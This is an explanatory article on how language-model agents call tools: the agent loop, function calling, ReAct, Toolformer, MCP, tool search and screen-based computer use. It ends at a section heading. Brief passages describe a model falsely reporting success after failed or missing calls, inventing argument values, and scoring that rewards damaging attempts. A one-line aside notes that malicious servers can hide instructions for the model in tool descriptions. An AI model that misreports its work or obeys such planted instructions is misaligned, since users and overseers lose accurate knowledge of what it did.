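# How language model agents use tools, from APIs to virtual computers and built-in toolkits

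## How does a language model use a tool?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and in most current versions images too, and produces text. On its own, it can describe how to send an email but cannot send one. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until the task is over. People use agents to write programs, search the web, fill in forms, and manage calendars and inboxes.

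Engineers call the software around the model the harness. A tool is any operation outside the model that the model can request through the harness, such as a search, a file edit or a mouse click. The request, known as a tool call (or, at some companies, a function call), is structured text that names the tool and gives its arguments, the values the operation needs. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". When a chat assistant appears to search the web, the model has written a request and a separate program has done the searching.

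### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a description of every available tool, a few facts about the machine, and the user's request. The prompt and the model's output must together fit in the context window, the limited amount of text and images that a model can consider at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, the fragments that software cuts text into before a model processes it.

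According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, tool definitions take up part of the context window and developers pay for them as input, even before the model uses any of the tools. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this "just a soft suggestion".

The model then outputs either a message for the user or one or more tool calls. Before running the code for a call, the harness should check that the tool exists, that the arguments have the right form and that the user's permissions allow the operation. The harness then returns the result to the model as text, or as an image if the tool took a screenshot. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which each result includes the ID of its call, so that results can be matched to calls when the model makes several at once.

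The harness adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the full prompt. The model has no memory between runs, so this growing transcript is its only record of earlier steps. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of calls in answer to one request and fill the context window. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version when it passes a set size, a process engineers call compaction.

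The loop normally ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. It can end early if the output hits a length limit, the model refuses, or the harness reaches its maximum number of rounds (20 in OpenAI's sample code for operating a computer). Some tools, such as web search, run on the model company's servers, and the loop then runs there too. In that case, the developer's program usually receives an answer with the searches already done.

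### A definition and a call

The model receives a short definition of each tool. Here is one for an invented tool that changes the time of a calendar event. It is written in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values, and the layout is a simplified version of OpenAI's.

```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "description": "Change the time of an existing calendar event.",
  "parameters": {
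    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string", "description": "ID from find_events"},
      "start": {"type": "string", "description": "New start, local time"},
      "end": {"type": "string", "description": "New end, local time"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id"]
  }
}
```

The parameters are the schema: they list the arguments, give the type of each, and mark the ones that every call must include. A matching call looks like this:

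```json
{
  "call_id": "call_2",
  "name": "move_event",
  "arguments": {
    "event_id": "evt_417",
    "start": "2026-12-10T14:00:00"
  }
}
```

The model receives only this definition and, later, the result, not the code behind the tool. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers apply an "intern test" by asking whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model is given. Developers can also enforce the form of a call, for example with OpenAI's strict mode, which makes calls reliably fit the schema. However, a call that fits the schema isn't necessarily sensible, and the call above will fail even though it fits its schema completely.

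### Moving a meeting

This example is invented, but its calendar and mail services behave as Google documents them. A user asks an agent to move Tuesday's budget meeting to the same time on Thursday and tell the attendees. The harness offers three tools: find_events, move_event and send_email. Each tool uses the API (application programming interface) of Google Calendar or Gmail. An API is a set of operations that a program offers to other programs.

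The model first outputs a call to find_events for the word "budget" on Tuesday 8 December. The harness queries the calendar and returns one event, which has the ID evt_417, runs from 14:00 to 15:00, and lists the addresses of three attendees.

The second output is the move_event call shown above, with a new start on Thursday 10 December and no end. The harness turns it into a request to the Calendar API, with automatic guest notifications off because the agent will write to people itself. Any field missing from the request keeps its old value, according to *Events*, Google's reference page for this operation. The end therefore stays at 15:00 on Tuesday, 47 hours before the new start. The calendar returns error 400 with the message "The specified time range is empty." A developer in the forum thread *Time Range Error* got the same message for an appointment that started in April 2012 and ended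 in April 2011.

The harness passes the error text back as the result of the call, with a flag that marks it as a failure. Google's *Handle API errors* classes this error as permanent: sending the same request again is useless, and the remedy is to read the message and change the request. That is a job for the model. Its third output is the same call with an end of 15:00 on Thursday, and this time the calendar returns the updated event. (When a call is invalid or lacks an argument, Anthropic says, Claude tries two or three corrected versions before it apologises to the user.)

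The fourth output calls send_email with the three addresses, a subject line and two sentences of text. To send this through Gmail's API, the sender has to build a message in the standard email format, encode it as one long string and put the string in a field named "raw", according to Google's *Create and send email messages*. The tool's code does all of this, and none of these steps appear in the model's context. Gmail returns a message ID, which the harness passes to the model. In its fifth output, the model tells the user that the meeting is now on Thursday and that the attendees know. This output contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

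That makes five runs of the model and four tool calls, one of them wasted. The tool's code could have prevented the wasted call by keeping the meeting's length when given only a new start time, as the update_event calendar tool in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* does. OpenAI advises developers to move work from the model into code like this where they can. A tool description that asked for both the start and end times would probably have helped too.

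The order of the calls also mattered. If the model had written the calls for the move and the email together in its second output, as the format allows, three people could have read about a change that the calendar had just rejected.

Other failures are outside the model's control. An expired credential causes error 401, and the harness has to fetch a new one or send the user to log in again. Error 500 means that something broke on Google's side, and the right response is to wait and send the same request again, which was useless for the earlier error.

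### Other ways into a program

An API is the tidiest route, but it depends on other people's work. The software's owner must offer the operation to outside programs and issue a credential for it, and a developer must then wrap it as a tool. An operation the agent needs can be missing at either stage. For example, Gmail's API can send mail, but as of June 2026 the Gmail tools in Google's *MCP Reference* could search, read, label and draft mail but not send it. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.) An agent with only those tools would have to leave its note to the attendees as a draft.

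Typed commands need less setup. Many programs have a command-line interface (CLI), which lets a person or another program operate them by typing, and a single tool can reach all the ones on a machine. Codex has such a tool, named "shell", whose main argument is the command to run. In Bolin's example, the model writes "cat README.md" to print the contents of a file, and the harness returns the text. This only works with software that accepts commands and reports back in text, as most programs for developers do but a good deal of office software does not.

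When software offers no other interface for an agent, the agent can work through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people use. The software's maker need not have planned for agents, because the program already shows a picture on a screen and responds to a mouse and keyboard. The harness sends the model screenshots, and the model writes the actions to take. In OpenAI's guide, one call clicks a search field 405 pixels across and 157 down, then types "penguin". This approach is harder for the model, which has to find the search field in an image, and for the harness, which has to supply a computer with a screen.

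The model can also write a short program for the harness to run. The program still needs a way to control the target software, so it calls an API, issues commands or operates the GUI through a library such as Playwright, which controls a web browser. One call can then include a loop or a condition, so the model can move twelve meetings with one script instead of twelve calls. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends code even for work on a screen, with the tool for individual clicks and keystrokes as the alternative.

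### Tools that read and tools that change things

In the meeting example, find_events only looked up information, while move_event changed the calendar and send_email sent a message. Google labels its calendar tools along these lines. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* marks list_events as read-only, and that tool works with a credential that permits only reading. The update_event tool isn't marked read-only and needs a credential that permits writing.

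The credential is the stronger protection because the calendar service enforces it. The labels are the tool provider's own description, and Google notes that most client software treats them as untrusted. Google labels update_event as non-destructive, which by its definition means the tool can only add things, even though it can remove attendees and by default emails everyone on the invitation.

Tools that change things also differ in what happens when a call runs twice. Moving a meeting to Thursday twice has the same result as moving it once, but sending an email twice gives each recipient two copies. This can happen if the connection drops after Gmail sends the message but before it returns the ID, because the harness gets an error and may retry the call. A shell is harder to classify because one command may print a file and the next may delete it, so the harness has to check each command.

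### When the model reports success

The model produced the example's closing sentence, that the meeting had moved and the attendees knew, the same way it produces any other sentence. Bolin explains that in Codex, a message like this marks the end of the turn and returns control to the user. Nothing in the basic loop checks the message against the calendar, so a model could write the same sentence after a failed call or without making a call.

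In OpenAI's format for computer use, a call arrives with the status "completed" when the model has finished writing it, but the developer's program still has to execute it. This status in a log is therefore not evidence that the call was executed.

The updated event from the calendar and the message ID from Gmail are better evidence because they come from outside the model, but what they show is fairly limited. A message ID shows that Gmail accepted the message, but not that anyone received it or that the text gave the right day. A successful call can also do damage. When an update includes a list, Google's Calendar API replaces the entire existing list. If the user had also asked to add a colleague, and the model had sent an attendee list with only that colleague's address, the API would have removed the three original attendees and returned a valid event.

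OpenAI tells developers to check the actual outcome rather than rely only on the model's final answer. For the budget meeting, that means rereading the calendar to confirm that the right event is on Thursday from 14:00 to 15:00 with all three attendees still on it, and opening the sent message to check the day and the addresses. The agent can reread the calendar itself by calling find_events again, but the check should rely on the entry returned to the harness, because the model's account of that entry is only text.

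## How do models learn to call tools, and how are existing services connected?

A language model first learns to continue text, mostly text that people wrote for other people. Very little of that text shows a writer stopping mid-sentence to request a calculation in an exact format and then waiting for the answer. Researchers first got models to make such requests by putting worked examples in the prompt, and later trained models to make them.

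### Examples in the prompt

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) left PaLM-540B, a large Google model, unchanged and wrote a few worked examples for its prompt, in which thoughts, actions and observations alternate. For questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model could search for an article and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. Thoughts had no effect outside the transcript, but the model could use them to split up the question, note what a search had found or pick a better search term, and its next action could build on them.

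The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of such questions, and Fever, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia.

| What the examples in the prompt contained | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Thoughts, no actions | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Thoughts, no actions, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions, no thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Thoughts and actions (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |
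| ReAct, with the majority vote as a fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |

Access to Wikipedia helped on Fever, but on HotpotQA ReAct did slightly worse than thoughts alone. Yao and colleagues read samples of the failed HotpotQA runs. With thoughts alone, 56% of failures came from invented facts or reasoning. ReAct had no failures of that kind, but 47% of its failures were reasoning errors, including runs that kept repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

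The gains were larger on tasks that consist mostly of actions. With only one or two examples in its prompts, ReAct had a higher success rate than earlier agents trained on thousands of tasks. The difference was 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, and 10 points in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the ALFWorld result. In its experiments, performance came from the close similarity between the examples and the task, and alternating thoughts with actions gave no benefit. Even swapping words for synonyms affected the results. The Fever gain came from looking facts up, which these findings don't count against. But they suggest that a prompted agent needs examples that closely match each task, and nobody can write those in advance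 for every calendar and mailbox.

Yao and colleagues had already tried an alternative when they fine-tuned smaller models (trained them a little further) on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in a correct answer. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) beat every prompting method used on a model with 62 billion.

### Toolformer's filter

Selecting runs by their final answer requires questions with known answers. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) instead used ordinary web text and only a handful of demonstrations per tool to teach GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to call tools. The five tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system.

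Toolformer first prompted GPT-J to insert possible tool calls into existing texts, then executed every call. Most of the calls were useless, so it kept only those whose results made the text that followed easier to predict.

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the tokens of a text, with a call $c$ at position $i$ and a result $r$. If $z$ is any extra text placed in front, the model's loss on the continuation is

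$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \, \log p(x_j \mid z, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss is high when the real continuation is improbable. The filter keeps the call if

$$\min\big(L_i(\varnothing),\; L_i(c)\big) - L_i(c, r) \;\geq\; \tau$$

where $\varnothing$ means no extra text and $\tau$ is a threshold. The comparison is thus with the better of two alternatives, no call at all and a call without its result. The second alternative matters because the wording of a call can itself be a hint. A question about the length of the Nile suggests that a length is coming, and the filter gives no credit for that.

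The weights $w$ add up to 1. They fall in equal steps from the first token after the call and reach zero at the sixth, so only the first five tokens count. With $\tau = 1$ and natural logarithms, the result must therefore make those five tokens about 2.7 times as probable, on a weighted geometric average.

The Nile question scored 2.08 because the text went on to give the length the tool had returned. A call that divided 85 by 23, in a sentence where 23 was a percentage, scored −0.02. The filter also made mistakes. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" returned a passage about a pop single and still scored 0.92, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. Schick and colleagues think a little of this noise may help by teaching the model not to follow every result blindly.

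Useful calls were rare for some tools. More than a million documents yielded only 3,680 calculator examples at a threshold of 0.5 and 138 at a threshold of 2.0.

Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the texts with the surviving calls. The resulting model correctly completed 53.5% of one set of factual statements missing their final word, compared with 34.9% without calls. It also beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size. However, the question-answering tool was itself a language model trained to answer factual questions, so part of the gain came from that other model's knowledge.

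Toolformer couldn't have moved the budget meeting, which required passing an ID from find_events to move_event. Its training texts contained no example of one call using the result of another, and it was allowed only one call per input.

### Function calling and reinforcement learning

Toolformer could use only the five tools it was trained on. In 2023 OpenAI released models fine-tuned to read function definitions in the prompt and output matching calls, a feature known as function calling. Developers could now add a tool by describing it, without training anything, and other companies soon offered the same feature. The definition and call for move_event in the previous section follow this pattern.

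Developers now also train tool use with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times in a practice environment with working tools, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The idea is older than ReAct. The ReAct paper cites WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that learned to browse the web through imitation and reinforcement learning.

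Toolformer's filter scored a call by how much it helped the model predict the next five tokens. A score for the whole task can reward a search whose result becomes useful only six calls later, or a corrected call after an error message. It can also reward an attempt that causes damage the scoring program doesn't check for. If the program checks only a meeting's time, an attempt that sets the right time but deletes the attendee list gets full marks.

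Tests of tool use have grown along with the training. In one test described by VentureBeat, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted 250 tasks from Scale's MCP Atlas benchmark with 36 sets of tools connected. The model did equally well whether it had every tool definition in its prompt or had to look up the ones it needed.

### Why a valid call can be the wrong call

Training makes badly formed calls rare, and constraining the model's output can rule them out. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software that enforces a schema removes the tokens that would break it and picks from the rest. If the schema limits a ticket's priority to low, medium, high or critical, the model can't write "urgent". Schick and colleagues used a crude version of this to turn off Toolformer's tools for comparison, by setting the probability of the marker that opens a call to zero.

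The constraint does not ensure that the model chooses the right value from those permitted. For example, "critical" and "low" both fit the schema, even when the user never mentioned priority. If a field is required and the model lacks the information, it may invent a value to satisfy the schema when it should have asked the user.

Schemas also leave out conventions such as date formats. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a ticket tool's schema defines the due date only as a string. That allows both "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024", but the service may accept only one of them. Adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's tests. Samples help less when an argument has the right format but the wrong value, such as an event ID that belongs to a different meeting.

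### One protocol for many services

Function calling standardised the model's side of the exchange, but developers still had to write code to connect each application to each service. Connecting M applications to N services this way takes M × N integrations, or 500 for 10 applications and 50 services. If they all follow a shared protocol, each needs only one implementation, and the total drops to M + N, or 60. The actual saving is a little smaller because implementations differ in which features and versions they support.

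Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect models to existing services. Nate Barbettini, a contributor to the protocol, says in TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* that its early design drew heavily on the Language Server Protocol, which had solved a similar problem for code editors and programming languages.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user runs, such as a chat assistant, and includes the harness described in the previous section. A server offers tools, and can be a small program on the user's own machine or a remote service. The host creates a separate client for each server, and that client communicates only with that server. The full conversation stays with the host, so a calendar server receives the arguments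 of a calendar call but not the rest of the chat or other servers' data.

To find out what a server offers, the client sends a request named tools/list. The server returns a name, a description and a schema for each tool, and the host puts them in the model's prompt. When the model writes a call, the client forwards it. The calendar search from the meeting example would look like this, with an invented tool and invented arguments in the protocol's current format:

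```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_events",
    "arguments": {"query": "budget", "date": "2026-12-08"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "my-app", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
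  }
}
```

The model supplies only the tool name and the arguments. The client adds everything else.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes two kinds of errors. If the tool doesn't exist or the request is malformed, the client receives a protocol error, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. If the tool itself fails, as when the calendar rejected the empty time range, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag, which the client should pass to the model.

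A server can also reply that it needs more input. The client then gets that input, usually from the user, and resends the original call with it attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask for confirmation before a query deletes data.

### Logging in

The calendar server has to identify whose calendar to open. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" pages. The client's first request carries no credential, so the server rejects it with error 401 and directions for logging in. The client then opens a browser page where the user logs in, so the password never enters the model's context. The user also approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The browser returns a short code to the client, which exchanges it for an access token and attaches the token to every later request.

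A server must accept only tokens issued for that server, so a calendar server must reject a token issued for a notes service. Clients should follow the principle of least privilege and request only the scopes they need. If an agent tries to write a file with a token that only covers reading, the server can return error 403 and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask the user to grant it. A server may also list only the tools that the current scopes allow, so move_event might not appear in the tool list for an agent with read-only access.

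Authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers on the user's own machine take their credentials from that machine's settings instead. When a server doesn't specify the required scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, so the user relies on the server's developer to have kept that list short.

The login is also designed for a person at a browser. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, note that more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud while the user is away, or that hand part of a task to other agents. They want servers to recognise each of these agents by its own identity instead of by long-lived tokens and manually pasted API keys.

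### Who uses MCP and who runs it

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced support the following month. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in Claude's directory of connectors, which are ready-made links between an agent and services such as Slack or Gmail. Anthropic says millions of people use these connectors every day.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software libraries for building clients and servers. This figure is a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems often download the same library each time they build a program. Honeycomb.io, which makes tools for diagnosing software faults, gives a more informative figure, saying that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service.

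In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic set up the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A group of core maintainers sets the protocol's direction, and working groups review proposals in their own areas. David Soria Parra, who co-invented MCP at Anthropic, is still one of its two lead maintainers.

The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, changed how servers keep track of clients. Previously, a client opened a session, and every later request had to reach the machine that held that session in memory. This worked for one program on a laptop, but Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* describes how it became a serious obstacle once the company ran MCP servers across its cloud. Each request now carries all the information needed to answer it, so any machine can respond.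 Requests to remote servers also carry the tool's name in a header, where a company's gateway can read it and block certain calls, such as every call to send_email.

The change breaks compatibility with some existing systems, but features marked for removal in the new version will work for at least another twelve months. GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, had its server ready before the release.

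Under the redesign, a server that keeps a shopping cart between calls returns an ID for the cart as ordinary text, and the model has to repeat that ID in each later call. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session data because the model can see the ID and pass it from tool to tool. In a long task, though, compaction could drop the ID from the transcript, and the agent would be unable to identify the cart in later calls.

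### The cost of many tools

When services are easy to connect, people connect many of them. In late 2025, Anthropic published the size of the tool definitions for a plausible office setup with five services: GitHub for code, Slack for workplace chat, and three that monitor running software.

| Server | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
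| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

These definitions take up 27.5% of a 200,000-token context window before the user types anything. Adding Jira, a project-tracking program, uses about 17,000 more tokens and raises the share to 36%. The largest set of definitions that Anthropic mentions from its own work took up 134,000 tokens, two thirds of a window that size.

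The harness resends the definitions every time the model runs. Moving the budget meeting took five runs, so with the 58 tools in the table it would require sending 275,000 tokens of definitions, nearly all of them about code, chat and monitoring. Caching makes this cheaper because the model company stores its processed version of the start of a prompt and reuses it as long as that part stays the same. The specification therefore recommends that servers always list their tools in the same order. Cached definitions still take up space in the context window.

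A larger window only solves part of the problem. In a million tokens, the 58 definitions would take up 5.5%, but the model would still have to choose among 58 tools. Anthropic's most common failures are the wrong tool and the wrong arguments, especially when names are as close as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. Two servers may even offer tools with the same name, such as "search". The Model Context Protocol specification advises hosts to add a prefix for each server, and not to rely on the name that a server gives itself, which another server may share. (A malicious server can also hide instructions for the model in a tool's description.)

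### Tool search

With tool search, most tool definitions stay out of the prompt until a task requires them. The developer marks those tools as deferred and gives the model a search tool. When a task involves GitHub, the model searches for "github", and the software compares the query with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools. The software adds the full definitions of the matching tools to the context, and the model can then call those tools like any others. OpenAI's *Tool search* explains that new definitions go at the end of the context, which leaves the cached start of the prompt intact.

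In Anthropic's example, the search tool takes about 500 tokens and the three to five tools that it finds take about 3,000, compared with 72,000 for the full set. Including the other contents of the prompt, the total falls from 77,000 tokens to 8,700, a cut of 89%. (Anthropic's text gives 85%.)

How much context deferring tools saves depends on how the developer organises them. OpenAI's models still see the name and description of a deferred function that isn't in a group, so only its schema is left out of the context. For a group of functions or an MCP server, the model sees one name and description for the whole set. OpenAI recommends groups of fewer than 10 functions and says it has mainly trained its models to search groups and MCP servers.

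Tool search also improved accuracy in Anthropic's tests with large sets of tools. Claude Opus 4 went from 49% to 74%, and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points because it made fewer errors to begin with. Tool search eliminated a similar share of each model's errors, 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5.

Tool search reduced GPT-5.4's total token use on the MCP Atlas tasks by 47% without changing its accuracy. Accuracy may have stayed the same because the model was already good at choosing from a long list. The benchmarks also differ, so the tasks may explain the result as much as the models do.

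The existing figures compare a full list of tools with a searchable one. They support tool search for large collections, but they don't show how accuracy falls as tools are added or at what point a list becomes too long. Measuring that would require giving one model the same tasks with 10, 50 and 200 tools. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic suggests considering search from about 10 tools, or once definitions exceed 10,000 tokens. OpenAI's rule of thumb is in the same range, with a suggested limit of 20 functions at the start of a turn.

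Searching for tools takes extra time and can fail to find the right one. A tool named query_db_orders with the description "Execute order query" may not turn up when the model looks for a customer's purchases, and the model may then conclude that no such tool exists. Anthropic advises developers to write fuller descriptions and to keep the three to five most used tools always loaded. Scripts that combine many calls also save context by keeping intermediate results out of it.

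### Operations that nobody has exposed

MCP makes it easier to connect a service, but an operation can still be missing, and search can't find a tool that nobody wrote. The Gmail tools from Google described in the previous section, for example, couldn't send email. Paul D'Ambra, a product engineer quoted in Anthropic's July announcement, works on analytics that show owners of MCP servers "what tools are missing that their users would want to use".

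Owners may leave out an operation because they haven't thought of it, because adding it would take too much work, or because they don't want agents to have it. Plenty of software has no server at all. If a company runs its payroll on an old desktop program that has no API and accepts no typed commands, an agent has to use the GUI, as the payroll clerk does.

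## How does a model operate a virtual computer through its screen?

An agent that can operate the old payroll program the way the clerk does can also operate nearly all other office software, without an API or MCP server. Developers call such an agent a computer-use agent.

The first general release came on 22 October 2024, when Anthropic announced a public beta in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* says Claude could move a cursor, click and type "when run through the appropriate software setup", so developers had to supply the computer. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which worked in a browser on OpenAI's own servers. That July, OpenAI made it part of ChatGPT's agent mode, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Anthropic Unleashes Claude as Your Digital Co-Worker*. Google first offered a separate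 Gemini 2.5 model for computer use and later built the ability into a general model, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

### The screenshot loop

The loop is the same as in the budget meeting example, but most results are screenshots. The harness turns each action the model outputs into mouse or keyboard input, and the next screenshot shows the effect. The computer is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on another computer and has its own screen and files.

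Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, describe the loop formally in two steps. The agent first chooses an action:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid g, h_t)$$

Here $g$ is the task and $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, which consists of every observation and action so far. The policy $\pi$ gives a probability to each possible action, and the agent draws its action $a_t$ from those probabilities. The software, written here as a function $f$, then responds:

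$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = f(s_t, a_t)$$

It takes its current state $s_t$ and the action, and returns a new state and a new observation $o_{t+1}$, usually a screenshot.

The agent receives only an observation, such as a screenshot, and not the computer's full state. A screenshot doesn't show parts of the state such as minimised windows, rows further down a spreadsheet or an email that has just arrived in a closed inbox, so the agent has to open or scroll to them.

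In practice the history is also incomplete, because images fill the context window quickly. Aggarwal and Welleck's harness deletes the ten oldest screenshots whenever the total reaches twenty. In its tests, *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used a harness for the Kimi models that keeps only the current screenshot and the two before it, plus a text record of earlier steps. If the agent saw an invoice number five screens ago and didn't write it down, it may have to open the invoice again.

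OpenAI's computer tool offers nine actions: click, double_click, drag, move, scroll, keypress, type, wait and screenshot. One call can list several actions, which the harness carries out in order before it returns a screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes similar batches. Batches work well for filling in a familiar form, but if the first click opens an unexpected window, the model may type the text that follows in the wrong place.

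The wait action gives programs time to react. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' tests with a very fast connection, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window but received a screenshot taken before the window appeared, so it had to request another.

The harness can also carry out a correct action wrongly. Aggarwal and colleagues built a small program that records the input it receives, then sent it 94 kinds of action through a common set of control tools. Eleven failed, including a request to type "<" that produced ">" and accented letters that disappeared. Separately, a harness for Gemini scrolled up when the model's command was to scroll down. Anyone who looked only at the final result would have blamed the model for these errors.

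### Moving the meeting with a mouse

Suppose the agent has to move the budget meeting in an invented calendar program, which is open to the right week on a virtual machine. The screen is 1440 pixels wide and 900 high, and coordinates give the distance in pixels across and then down from the top left corner.

| Output | What the latest screenshot shows | What the model requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No screenshot yet | A screenshot |
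| 2 | The budget meeting on Tuesday at 14:00 | Drag from (450, 625) to (810, 625) |
| 3 | The meeting on Thursday, and a box that offers to notify guests | Click "Don't send" at (620, 520) |
| 4 | The meeting on Thursday at 14:00 | Click the meeting at (810, 625) |
| 5 | Details of the meeting, with three guests and a row of icons | Click the envelope icon at (905, 410) |
| 6 | An empty message to the three guests | Click the subject line, type a subject, press Tab, type the text |
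| 7 | The finished message | Click "Send" at (1010, 820) |
| 8 | The calendar, with the notice "Message sent" | Nothing: the model reports to the user |

That makes eight runs of the model and seven calls, compared with five runs and four calls through the API. The agent didn't need an event ID, and it avoided the error about an empty time range because this calendar keeps a meeting's length the same when you drag it. The agent could also send the email, which it couldn't do with the Gmail tools in Google's MCP server.

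However, an hour is 50 pixels tall in this calendar, so if the agent releases the mouse button 25 pixels too low, the meeting moves to 14:30. The program reports no error, so the mistake is visible only in the next screenshot.

### Finding the place to click

To move the meeting, the model had to turn "the budget meeting" into the point (450, 625). Researchers call finding the exact place on a screen that matches an intended action "grounding". Early models that could describe a screenshot well were often poor at grounding. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 located the right element for 16.2% of the 1,272 instructions in a test called ScreenSpot, and GPT-4o for 18.3%.

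One workaround was to avoid coordinates. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) proposed drawing marks, such as numbers, on regions of the image before the model saw it. The model could then answer "7", and software would look up the location of region 7. This works for buttons, but an empty calendar slot on Thursday afternoon may not have a number.

Gou and colleagues instead trained a separate model for grounding, called UGround. A general model such as GPT-4o describes the target in the screenshot, for example as "the envelope icon below the guest list", and UGround returns its coordinates. UGround scored 73.3% on ScreenSpot with the test's own instructions, and 81.4% when GPT-4o first turned those instructions into descriptions. On desktop screens, it found 82.5% of text elements but only 63.6% of icons and similar controls.

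A later and much larger version reached 89.4%. Tasks need many clicks, though, so errors add up. If each click had the same independent chance of success, ten in a row would all succeed 4% of the time at 73.3% accuracy and 33% of the time at 89.4%. An agent can recover from a click that did nothing, because the next screenshot looks the same as the last, but a click on the wrong button may already have deleted something.

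UGround wrote its coordinates as ordinary text, and general models soon learned to do the same. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, considered this ability the most important new feature of the October 2024 Claude release, since earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't give reliable coordinates for a screenshot. Aggarwal and Welleck conclude that a model with enough training needs neither overlays nor a separate grounding model. The same model now writes code, solves mathematics problems and outputs screen coordinates for a click, such as "450, 625".

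*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) lists click errors among the main ways current agents fail, along with actions unrelated to the current step.

### When the image is smaller than the screen

The model's coordinates refer to the image it receives, which may be smaller than the screen. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* lists image limits of 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1.15 million pixels in total for the Claude 4.6 models. A common 1920 × 1080 screen has about 2.07 million pixels. If the harness sends the full screenshot, Anthropic's servers shrink it without notice, and clicks can miss their targets.

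Anthropic therefore advises developers to shrink screenshots themselves, so that they know the scale. The harness then converts each coordinate back:

$$x_{\text{screen}} = x_{\text{model}} \cdot \frac{W_{\text{screen}}}{W_{\text{image}}}$$

where $W$ is the width. The vertical coordinate uses the heights in the same way. For a 1920 × 1080 screen and a 1280 × 720 image, the factor is 1.5, so (600, 400) in the image means (900, 600) on the screen. A harness that skipped the conversion would click 300 pixels too far left and 200 too high, which in a calendar probably means the wrong day.

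Shrinking an image also blurs small text. According to Gou and colleagues, screenshots often need more than 1,000 pixels to be legible, but the open model family they adapted originally accepted images only 336 pixels wide. Newer models reduce the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge, so a 1920 × 1080 screenshot does not need to be shrunk.

### OSWorld and the choice between pictures and text

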